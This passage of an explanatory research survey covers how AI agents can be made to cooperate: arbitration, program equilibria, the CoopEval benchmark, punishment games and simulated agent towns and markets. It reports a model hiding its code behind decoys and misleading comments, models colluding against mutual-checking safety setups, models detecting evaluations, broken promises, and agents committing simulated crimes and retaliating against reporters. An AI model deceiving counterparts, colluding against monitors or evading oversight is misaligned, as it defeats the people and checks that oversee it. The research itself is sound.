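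Many jobs require a mix of methods. If an agent writes a program, a second agent can rerun the tests, but someone still has to judge whether the tests cover what the client wanted.

### Arbitration and the owner's other assets

A stake large enough to deter cheating may still be too small to compensate the victim. If an agent steals 50 and loses a stake of 36, the client is short by 14 even after receiving the entire stake. The agent's owner may have plenty of money elsewhere, but a smart contract can take only what someone has placed under its control.

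Law can reach further than escrow or stakes. In June 2026, the American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that administers arbitration, introduced its Legal Context Protocol for dealings between AI agents. In arbitration, people or companies agree to let a private arbitrator settle their disputes. An AI agent has no legal personality, so a claim must be brought against whoever is legally responsible for it, usually the owner.

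An arbitrator can order that owner to repay the whole loss. If the owner refuses, the client can ask a court to enforce the award against bank accounts and other property outside the blockchain. More than 170 countries have joined the 1958 New York Convention, under which their courts generally enforce awards made abroad. An arbitrator can also look at evidence that a smart contract cannot read, such as the two sides' messages about what the job included. If an evaluator under ERC-8183 took a bribe, the verdict on the blockchain would stand, but an arbitrator could still order the parties to return the money.

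None of this helps if the client does not know who the owner is. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) describes x401, a protocol from the identity company Proof that lets a website require an agent to be linked to a person with a verified government ID. This link would give the client someone to pursue and make it harder to escape a bad reputation by changing names. But it would also bring back a central party that everyone has to trust to check identities.

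Some large companies already refuse to deal with agents they cannot identify. In September 2026, Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, partly because it did not identify itself as an AI agent. Daodu reports that JPMorgan Chase has also barred outside agents from its customers' accounts.

Arbitration is slow and expensive compared with the transactions it would have to protect. It makes sense for a client who has lost $100,000 to a known company's agent, but nobody would start a case over a ten-cent x402 payment. A dishonest seller could collect many such payments before any single buyer had lost enough to complain.

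## Agents that read each other's code before they act

Escrow, stakes and arbitration all depend on a third party to hold money or judge breaches. Software agents might manage without one, because an agent can show its counterpart the code that will make its decision. If the counterpart's code reads it before either agent acts, the counterpart can refuse to cooperate with an agent that plans to cheat, which can remove the reward for cheating.

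### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Suppose Ann's agent and Ben's agent meet once, and each must either take $1 for itself or have $3 paid to the other. The numbers come from Filan's *49* (2026), a podcast interview with Carnegie Mellon researcher Caspar Oesterheld. The table gives the payoff to Ann's agent first.

| | Ben's agent pays | Ben's agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's agent pays | $3, $3 | $0, $4 |
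| Ann's agent takes | $4, $0 | $1, $1 |

Whatever Ben's agent does, Ann's agent earns $1 more by taking the dollar, and the same is true for Ben's. So each ends up with $1, although they could have had $3 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists call paying "cooperating" and taking "defecting".

In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), players submit programs instead of choosing actions directly, and each program can read the other's text before it picks an action. Suppose Ann and Ben submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and Ann and Ben earn $3 each. If Ann submits anything else, the texts differ and Ben's program defects, which leaves Ann with at most $1. The same is true for Ben if he switches. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium, a set of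 programs such that nobody gains by replacing their own while the others keep theirs.

The programs cooperate only if their texts match exactly. Both defect if one text has an extra space or states the same rule in the opposite order, as "if the texts differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate". Ann and Ben would have to agree on the text in advance, which is hard if they write their programs at different times or have never met.

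Looser text comparisons are easy to fool. Filan took part in a tournament where many entrants checked the opponent's code for a phrase that signaled cooperation. Oesterheld recalls that in an earlier tournament, the winning program contained the right words and defected anyway.

### Proving that the other program will cooperate

One fix is to judge the other program by what it does instead of how its author wrote it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) studies programs that search for a proof about their opponent. The best known, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise.

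A FairBot cooperates only if it proves that the other program will. When two FairBots meet, what each will do therefore depends on what it can prove about the other. Andrew Critch poses the outcome as a puzzle in *osgt is weird*. The tempting but wrong answer is that both programs give up and defect because the proof would go in circles forever.

In fact they cooperate. Call the statement "both programs cooperate" S. The argument goes as follows:

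1. If S had a proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, so S would be true.
2. The programs' own proof system can carry out step 1. It can therefore prove that if S is provable, S is true.
3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that whenever a system can prove this about a statement, it can also prove the statement itself.
4. S therefore has a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate.

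Real programs can't search for proofs forever. Critch showed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that the result still holds if each program checks only proofs up to some length, as long as the limit is high enough. The two programs can have different limits, and differences in spacing or wording no longer matter.

Ann gains nothing by replacing her FairBot. Ben's FairBot cooperates only after proving that her program will cooperate too, so she can never collect the $4. If each program instead cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect, both defect, even though this rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. The proof uses the same four steps, with "both programs defect" as S.

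The drawback is that someone must be able to prove things about the other program. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) warn in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that this may be difficult or impossible if the program is a large neural network.

### Running the other program

Ann's program could also run Ben's to see what it does, then copy its choice. But if Ben's program does the same, each run starts another and neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives a simple fix. With a small probability, say 5%, the program cooperates without running the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program to see how that program would act against it, and copies the result.

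If both agents use this program, each simulation has a 5% chance of being the last, so there are 19 simulations on average. The last simulation cooperates, and each earlier program copies the result of the simulation it ran, so both agents always cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

Ann can't gain by cheating here either. If she always defects, Ben's program still cooperates 5% of the time, so she earns $1.15 on average instead of $3. Cooperating only some of the time also earns her less than $3, because each percentage point she adds to her chance of cooperating costs her 1 cent but brings her 2.85 cents by making Ben's program more likely to cooperate.

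Programs that use proofs and programs that use simulation can also cooperate with each other, according to Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). Both kinds cooperate with a program that always cooperates, which is a drawback because they could earn $4 by defecting against it.

With three agents, the simulations may never end. If every program simulates the two others with probability 95%, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average. Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, avoids this but can hide who is to blame. If Ann's program sees Ben's defect, it can't tell whether Ben's is cheating or punishing Cal's.

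Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines how many rounds of simulation to run. Each simulated program receives the list with the first entries removed, so it has fewer rounds left. A program can then simulate all the others and still finish. They prove that without a shared list, simulation cannot support every outcome that exact copying can. Someone therefore has to supply random numbers that all the agents accept.

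### Language models as programmers

People wrote the programs in this theory by hand. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests whether language models can read and write such programs.

In the first test, 12 models read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the programs' names and comments removed, and 84% with every variable name scrambled as well. This question is easier than the one that matters in a program equilibrium. A strategy that punishes defection and one that never does would both count as cooperative in this test, but an agent could safely cheat only the second.

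In the main experiment, copies of the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each pair met ten times, and each meeting lasted ten rounds. Before writing a new program, each copy saw its opponent's previous one. The new program could also read the opponent's current code during play. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some copies only to maximize their score, some to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some to deceive the opponent where it helped.

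Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the models played the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's color, the opponent loses two points.

Cooperative, deceptive and score-maximizing models all did best against cooperative opponents. The other two types exploited the cooperative models to some degree, but the models told to deceive did not substantially outscore their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated a population in which types with above-average scores become more common, to see which types would last. Score maximizers took over in the Coin Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix.

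One deceptive model in the Coin Game noticed that its opponent always followed the same simple rule. It planned a program that would predict the opponent's next step and choose the best reply. Because the opponent would later see the code, the plan included a decoy function that looked like a simple rule, a misleading comment, and bland names for the prediction code. The finished program kept a bland name but left out the decoy and the comment, so a careful reader could still have found the prediction step. A model with more skill or practice might hide that step better.

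The programs read their opponents' code most in the first meeting and much less after that. By then, the models had switched to studying the opponent's previous program and writing a new one in response. This is closer to ordinary repeated play than to a program equilibrium, where the threat comes from a program that reads the code it is currently facing.

A smaller experiment came closer to Tennenholtz's idea. Pairs of DeepSeek-V3 models, working separately, wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar code. Over ten games of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated in the round before. But the instructions also suggested starting with cooperation and falling back on tit for tat, which would produce high cooperation rates even if the programs never compared code. There was no control group, so it is unclear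 which explanation is right. The instructions also suggested that a program might cooperate with opponents whose code was very short, which would benefit a one-line program that always defects.

### Partial transparency and collusion

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, November 2026) formalizes the theory of proof-searching programs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, and the work took about two months.

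The Lean proofs confirm that two FairBots cooperate. They also show that FairBot defects against the program that cooperates unless it can prove its opponent defects, while that program cooperates. Neither program refers to payoffs, so swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other and turns every proof into an equally long proof of the swapped statement. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions, and FairBot must be the one that defects because it never cooperates with a defector.

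Duclaux and colleagues also consider agents that have only partial information about each other's programs, such as test results or which company made them. Suppose Ben's agent can test Ann's program on sample cases but can't read it. If Ann can swap in a program that gives the same answers in the tests and then defects in the real deal, Ben's agent can't make its choice depend on hers. Duclaux and colleagues prove that when both sides can do this, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game, leaving aside outcomes where players choose programs at random. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both defect. Tests are therefore useful only if the agent being tested can't distinguish them from a real deal, which is already a concern with AI systems that recognize when someone is evaluating them.

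They also computed the equilibria for a set of eight programs under partial transparency, measured as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes, from 0 to 1. Each program cooperated only if it was confident enough that it faced a program it would cooperate with. When the required confidence was 80%, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. When the required confidence was 50%, the transparency needed for full cooperation fell to 0.14.

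These thresholds apply only to eight chosen programs in one game, and the results for some pairings assume an answer to an unsolved question about how long certain proofs must be. If that assumption is wrong, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold.

Duclaux and colleagues treat this cooperation as a danger. Some safety methods have AI models check each other's work. The models are in a prisoner's dilemma if each would gain by reporting the other but both are better off when neither does. Cooperation then means keeping quiet. More transparency makes this collusion easier, so designers may want to limit what the models can learn about each other.

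Auctions have the same problem. Landis and Schwartzbach showed that bidders can use smart contracts to agree on low bids, and bidding programs that read each other might do so without a contract. An operator who hid the bidders' code to prevent this would also make it harder for honest agents to trust one another.

### Unreadable networks, false code and bad equilibria

An AI agent's decisions usually come from a neural network, which Lin, Zhu and colleagues describe in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) as millions of numbers that mean nothing to other agents. Like Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, they have a language model write an ordinary program that acts in its place. Other agents can read this program, but it binds the agent only for that deal, and the model can write a different one for the next.

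With simulation, Ben's agent would only have to run the network, not read it. But Ann would have to give Ben a working copy, which he could also use to search for weaknesses. Oesterheld points out that, for a similar reason, trading firms don't reveal their algorithms to competitors.

The code an agent shows must also be the code that runs. Tennenholtz assumes that a shared computer runs both programs and that the players carry out the actions the programs choose. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran the programs themselves. Without such an arrangement, Ann could show Ben a FairBot but use a program that always defects. Hardware attestation or a public blockchain could guard against this. The agents would then depend on an outside party again, but that party would only have to identify or run the code, not judge anyone's conduct. Someone would still have to evaluate work such as a translation, as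 under escrow.

Even if all of this works, the agents may settle on a bad outcome. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, because neither side gains by changing only its own program. Duclaux and colleagues found equilibria among their eight programs with full cooperation, with mutual cooperation about 61% of the time, and with none. Their simulated populations all reached full cooperation when programs could identify each other exactly, but two agents that meet once don't go through the process that led those populations there.

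Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can support any outcome the players' strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if all the others tried to punish it. In the example, that minimum is $1. Ann could therefore publish a program that cooperates 60% of the time if Ben submits a matching program that always cooperates, and that defects if he submits anything else. With the matching programs, Ann would earn $3.40 on average and Ben $1.80. Ben would do best to accept, because he would get at most $1 if he refused.

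## CoopEval, a test of four enforcement mechanisms on language models

Agents that cannot read each other's code can still cooperate if they remember how others have behaved, or if someone enforces an agreement between them. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested both approaches on language models. They used four games in which everyone does better if all cooperate, but selfish players end up defecting:

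- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and the other player nothing.
- **Traveler's dilemma.** Two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both get that many points. Otherwise, the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2. Naming 5 is best for the pair, but 4 earns 6 against a 5. The same reasoning leads from 4 to 3, and from 3 to 2.
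- **Trust game.** The first player has already put $1 into the second player's business, which quadruples any investment, and can add another $4. The second player decides, without seeing that choice, whether to split the proceeds. If the first invests and the second splits, each gets 10. If the second keeps everything, the first gets nothing. An investor who expects this holds back the $4, and both end up with 4.
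- **Public goods game.** Three players each have 1 point and can put it into a pot, which grows by half before everyone shares it equally. If all contribute, each gets 1.5, but a contributor gets back only 0.5 of their own point.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning, the older GPT-4o, and the inexpensive Qwen3-30B. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximize its own points. Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time.

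### How each mechanism can make cooperation pay

Under repetition, the same players keep meeting and can see what happened in earlier rounds. Suppose Ann's agent and Ben's agent play the prisoner's dilemma, and after each round there is a probability $\delta$ of another. Both cooperate until one defects, and after that both always defect. An agent that keeps cooperating earns 2 per round, for an expected total of $2/(1-\delta)$. An agent that defects now earns 3 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperation therefore pays if

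$$\frac{2}{1-\delta} \geq 3 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which is true when $\delta$ is at least ½. Tewolde and colleagues set it to 0.8, so cooperating was worth 10 and defecting 7. The same calculation gives a threshold of ¼ for the traveler's dilemma, ½ for the public goods game and ⅝ for the trust game.

The players must not know which round is the last. If they know, both agents defect in that round because neither can be punished later. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning carries back to the first round. Game theorists call this backward induction.

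Under reputation, partners change every round, so Ben's agent may never get the chance to punish Ann's for cheating. Ann's next partner can do it instead, if that partner sees her agent's record. But if Cal's agent defects against Ann's because hers cheated Ben's, Cal's record also shows a defection, which looks like cheating. A rule called "standing" solves this by marking down only agents that defect against a partner in good standing. To apply it, Cal's next partner needs to know that Cal's agent defected against Ann's and what Ann's agent had done before. Tewolde and colleagues tested one version of reputation that showed only a partner's own past rounds, and a fuller version that also showed the records of the partner's earlier partners.

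Agents may delegate their decision to a mediator, a third party that acts by a published rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good rule is to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect for an agent that delegates alone. If Ben's agent delegates, Ann's agent gets 2 by delegating and at most 1 by acting for itself. If Ben's agent defects on its own, the mediator defects for Ann's agent, so Ann's agent does no worse by delegating than by acting for itself.

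A contract attaches payments to actions. Suppose both agents sign a contract under which an agent that defects pays the other 2. Ann's agent then gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever Ben's agent does.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation in equilibrium, although reputation needs the fuller records and a long enough memory to make the threats credible. This doesn't mean that players will reach that equilibrium, since it is also an equilibrium for everyone to defect and reject any contract.

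### Results by game and by model

The models wrote the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposed one, all players voted, and the proposal with the most approvals took effect. Under the repetition and reputation mechanisms, players saw the last three rounds.

The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0% is what players get if all defect and 100% is what they get if all cooperate. For the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, each percentage is also the share of cooperative choices.

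| | All games | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 7% | 10% | 6% | 9% | 3% |
| Repetition | 59% | 77% | 36% | 89% | 33% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | 41% | 4% | 67% | 17% |
| Reputation, fuller records | 23% | 36% | 2% | 43% | 10% |
| Mediation | 70% | 83% | 67% | 81% | 47% |
| Contracts | 80% | 84% | 71% | 78% | 88% |

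Contracts and mediation did far better than reputation in every game except the trust game, where the gap was smaller. Their lead over repetition came mostly from the traveler's dilemma and the public goods game. Repetition had the highest score in the trust game, but that score reflects only how often the first player invested, because the total payoff is the same whether or not the second player shares.

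The next table shows what each model earned on the same scale, averaged over the four games.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 11% | 9% | 13% | 14% | −13% | 9% |
| Repetition | 62% | 63% | 65% | 59% | 50% | 54% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 38% | 28% | 20% | 33% | 34% | 40% |
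| Reputation, fuller records | 27% | 15% | 9% | 28% | 26% | 32% |
| Mediation | 86% | 87% | 85% | 76% | 24% | 58% |
| Contracts | 56% | 106% | 114% | 83% | 45% | 78% |

These figures measure earnings, so a model can score high by exploiting others. GPT-4o scored below zero without a mechanism because it cooperated about half the time in most games while the others defected. Both versions of Gemini earned more than 100% under contracts because other players paid them. Claude was sometimes too generous. In the public goods game with contracts, it averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed. That average is very uncertain because each combination of models played only three times.

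Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more. Without a mechanism, cooperation started low and nearly disappeared. With repetition, mediation or contracts, average payoffs rose to at least 99% of the cooperative level. Much of the gap between repetition and the other two mechanisms therefore came from models that play badly, which users might eventually abandon. The simulation could not include reputation, because results under reputation do not break down into fixed match-ups between models.

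### Why contracts and mediation did better

Once everyone has signed a good contract, a player no longer has to predict what the others will do. The models' contracts made cooperation at least as good as any alternative, whatever the others did, in 94% of cases in the public goods game and 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. The group needs only one good proposal, so weak models can benefit from a strong model's design. Mediation requires a little more of each player, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a good mediator even when one was available.

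Reputation is the most demanding of the four mechanisms, and the models handled it poorly. In the traveler's dilemma and the public goods game, all but the Gemini models undercut or free-rode 50–100% of the time in the first round, before anyone had a record. This gave later partners a reason to defect. The models also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. When models saw only their partners' own records, the average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 1.54 to 1.32 when the probability of another round, $\delta$, rose from 0.7 to 0.9, although a higher $\delta$ should encourage cooperation.

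Repetition worked about equally well at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. All three values are above the threshold of ½, so the result is little evidence of whether the models weigh the future as the theory assumes. A value below ½, at which selfish players should defect, would have been a better test.

The other reason for the gap is that the experimenters enforced the mediators and contracts. Their software counted the votes, carried out the mediator's rule and added or subtracted the contract payments, so no player could sign a contract and refuse to pay, and no mediator could take a bribe. The experimenters therefore acted as the central authority. A smart contract could enforce the same rules for actions on its own blockchain, but it would need an oracle for anything else.

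CoopEval also tested reputation under easier conditions than real agents may face. Its software recorded every action correctly and gave each player exactly one identity, whereas ERC-8004 doesn't guarantee that ratings are honest or that reviewers are separate parties. Even so, reputation recovered less than a third of the possible gain on average.

Without any enforcement, agents can only make promises. Tewolde and colleagues point out that defection remains the better choice in a one-round dilemma even when agents make promises. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) found that models sometimes broke public promises in ways that hurt both themselves and the group. Across six five-player games, the average rate of such broken promises ranged from 3% for GPT-5 to 14% for DeepSeek-v3.2.

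### Punishment that participants pay for

Groups can also enforce cooperation themselves by letting members punish one another. This creates a second dilemma, because punishing requires the punisher to give something up, while everyone benefits from the better behavior.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and a group without, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. In the group with sanctions, members could spend a token to give another member 1 token or take away 3. In an earlier experiment with this design, most human players had moved to the group with sanctions by the end.

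| | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | near 0% (final rounds) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
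| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% |

The reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, contributed less than the others, and most of them chose the group with sanctions less often. However, o3-mini always chose that group at medium reasoning, and it contributed more at high reasoning than at low. The high-reasoning result and the one for o1-preview each come from a single run. All the models preferred rewards to punishments, while the human players punished more than they rewarded.

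Later results from CoopEval make it doubtful that reasoning itself causes defection. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning and Qwen3-30B, which is not a reasoning model, also defected when there was no mechanism. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that developers may now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared twelve open-weight models with published human results. In the public goods game, four agents each received 20 points per round for ten rounds, and every point contributed returned 0.4 points to each agent. Human players start by contributing about half their points and give less over time, but they contribute more when they can punish other players. The option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could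 make the comparison, by up to 53% of the 20 points.

The models that spent the most on punishment also had the largest drops in contributions. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change. Bin Tareaf treats the punishment as the cause, but the same correlation could appear if falling contributions provoked more punishment. The comparison with humans is somewhat unfair to the models. Without punishment, several were already contributing nearly everything in the last round, so punishment could hardly have raised their contributions.

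Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, likewise found that punishment did not increase cooperation among Qwen 2.5 models, which sometimes punished players who contributed. Punishing contributors gives everyone a reason to contribute less. A contract's penalty, by contrast, applies automatically and only to the action specified in the contract.

### Do language models choose their best response?

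Strategyproofness predicts behavior only if participants recognize their best choice and make it. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that this assumption suits AI agents better than people, because developers train and deploy agents to optimize objectives. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) disagrees, arguing that a language model's choices depend on the wording of its prompt. A penalty designed for a perfectly rational cheater may then have no effect on the model.

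Capable models bid in auctions almost as theory predicts. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games and found nearly truthful bidding in second-price auctions. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, chose four older models that still make mistakes. With values between 0 and 49, these models bid too low by 0.5 to 5.3 on average. In an ascending auction, where each decision is simpler, the average error fell to between 0.1 and 1.2. Explaining to the models why honesty was safe also helped, but asking them to think about their opponents' beliefs made their play worse overall.

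Strategyproofness alone does not determine how honest models are. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found that truthfulness in a VCG auction varied by model. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) studied procedures that assign people to places such as jobs or schools. Models reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people do in comparable experiments. But top trading cycles, which is strategyproof, did not always produce more honesty than a procedure that is not.

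Other games show larger departures. In one of Bin Tareaf's tests, an agent could accept an offered share of 100 points or reject it and receive a guaranteed 40. Only one of the twelve models switched from rejecting to accepting at about the right point. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even those of 10 points. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, reversing the order of the two listed actions lowered another model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. These were small models that run on a single consumer graphics card, so the results may not apply to stronger ones.

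Stronger models also differ from one another. In Affonso's repeated games, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. In a round that the players knew was the last, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro never did. Cooperating in that round is a mistake for a player whose only goal is points, but it may be the best choice for one whose goals include fairness. A designer who does not know which goals the agents will have cannot calculate the right penalty.

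Teo's results suggest that some models recognize a type of game without working through its rounds. The largest Qwen 2.5 model contributed more when the game had no fixed end, as repeated-game theory predicts, but did not contribute less in a known last round. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) offers a more optimistic theory of repeated games, but it assumes that agents learn from the history of play and never rule out anything that can happen. Teo found no sign that the Qwen models revised their expectations during a game.

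These doubts affect some guarantees more than others. A strategyproof auction still protects Ann if Ben's agent bids foolishly, although the item may go to the wrong person. The faithful routing scheme and the auctions with deposits may not give this protection, because they rely on ex post Nash equilibrium. Repeated play and reputation also require agents to expect one another to punish cheating and to forgive those who punish it.

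Owners can sometimes avoid the problem by not using a language model for the decision. In a strategyproof auction, for example, a one-line program can submit the owner's true value. Repeated games have no equally simple solution, because the best move depends on how the other agents will respond.

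## Rule-breaking and enforcement in simulated markets and societies of AI agents

CoopEval's matrix games gave each agent only a few moves, and the experimenters' software enforced every contract. In an open-ended setting, agents can choose whom to deal with and whether to report or ignore cheating. Several research teams have built simulated towns and markets to test which kinds of enforcement work in such settings.

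*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days, with rules against theft, violence and arson but no enforcement. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 controlled all the agents, they committed no crimes and all ten survived. When Grok 4.1 Fast controlled them, they turned to violence and arson, and all ten died within four days.

### A town with four crimes

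*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) examined what would happen if something enforced the rules. The original software is not public, so the researchers built a smaller town from the published prompts and logs. It had 25 places and ten agents, all controlled by a newer Grok model, which they chose as the hardest case. Each agent took one turn per game hour, for two or three game days, and had 39 tools for actions such as moving, talking, voting and working. Four of these actions were crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing credits and setting fire to a building. In most of the runs, punching or intimidating also raised the offender's Influence, a score that determined the agent's wages.

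Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared several kinds of enforcement:

- **None.** The town's software carries out every action.
- **A signed record.** Every action becomes a signed entry in a permanent record, but nothing checks the entries.
- **Prevention.** The software checks each entry against fixed rules and refuses all four crimes before they take effect.
- **Punishment based on witnesses.** A victim or witness can report a crime. The chance of proving it matches real figures from New South Wales in Australia, from 6.5% for arson to 48.6% for intimidation.
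- **Punishment based on the signed record.** A report succeeds whenever the record contains the crime.

In the first study, signing every action without checking it made no clear difference. The table shows the totals from two later studies, with five runs for each row. Runs lasted three days when agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime, and two days when they could report from anywhere. One agent, Anchor, committed most of the crimes.

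| Where agents could report | Enforcement | Crimes | Crimes by the other nine agents | Reports | Reports proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police station | None | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Police station | Punishment, witnesses | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Police station | Punishment, signed record | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Police station | Prevention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anywhere | Punishment, witnesses | 154 | 28 | 50 | 21 |
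| Anywhere | Punishment, signed record | 118 | 11 | 39 | 36 |

The zeros under prevention follow from the design, since the software refuses to carry out crimes. The agents still kept trying, and the software refused 37 attempts in those five runs. In the first study, some versions of the rules allowed a limited number of each crime. In one run with these limits, agents used up their quota of intimidation and switched to punching. Rules of this kind therefore have to cover every harmful action, including the rare ones.

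Punishment did not stop Anchor, an agent whose profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict". When agents could report from anywhere, Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one game hour. Offenders also targeted the agents who had reported them.

The penalty was also too small. Intimidation, the most common crime, gained the offender 80 points of Influence, and a proven report took away 210. Offenders therefore lose Influence on average only if more than 38% of crimes lead to a sanction. With reports from anywhere, 31% of crimes led to a sanction with the signed record and 14% with witnesses. Hyland-Wood and colleagues make a similar calculation and conclude that offenders still came out ahead. The experiment gives little evidence of how a selfish agent would respond to an adequate penalty. Anchor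 might have ignored a larger one too, because in its written reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict, not as a loss.

The other nine agents committed 11 crimes when proof was certain, compared with 28 in the witness version. But the instructions for certain proof also told agents that a reported crime "is always proven", while those in the witness version said only that it might be, so the statement alone may have reduced crime.

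### When the host cheats

In all these runs, one honest program applied the rules. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary central log would have provided the same proof as their signed record. They therefore ran a further study in which the agents belonged to three organizations, and Anchor's organization hosted the town.

When the host was honest, nobody committed a crime. The dishonest host allowed its own agents' crimes, deleted them from the log and filed false reports against the other organizations' agents. Over five runs, Anchor committed 71 crimes. None of the 42 complaints about these crimes succeeded, while all 55 false reports did.

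In the decentralized version, every organization checks every action against the same rules, and an action takes effect only if every organization except the agent's own accepts it. The same tricks then produced no crimes and no false convictions.

The experimenters scripted the cheating, so the study does not show how often a real host would cheat. Under the decentralized rule, any organization can block the others' legitimate actions by refusing to accept them, but the script had the cheating organization always judge the others' actions honestly. The agents also could not attack the record-keeping software.

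The agents' response to the corrupt host was not scripted. Agents from the two honest organizations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although none had succeeded. None proposed expelling the host's agents, though they could have. Two days may have been too short for them to adapt, but the result gives no reason to expect agents to notice a dishonest center on their own.

The software can block only actions that its rules can define, such as a call to the stealing tool. It cannot detect whether a permitted message is misleading, which in a market could be the more common kind of fraud. Two of the authors designed CoordX, the record-keeping protocol they tested, and all three designed its rule system. To limit the effect of this conflict of interest, they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run.

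### A mediator, a court and private punishment

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compares prevention with punishment in a market of 18 agents, all running on the model DeepSeek-V3. Each agent produces one of three goods at a cost of 1 per unit and gains 3 from every unit it consumes of the other two, so it has to barter. An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing in return. After 50 rounds, Ng and Shen begin adding simple programs that always cheat, 4 at first and 16 by the end.

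They tested seven mechanisms, one at a time. Four of them differ mainly in when they act and who pays:

- **Mediator.** If both parties hand a trade to the mediator, it exchanges the goods on the agreed terms and neither can cheat. There is no fee.
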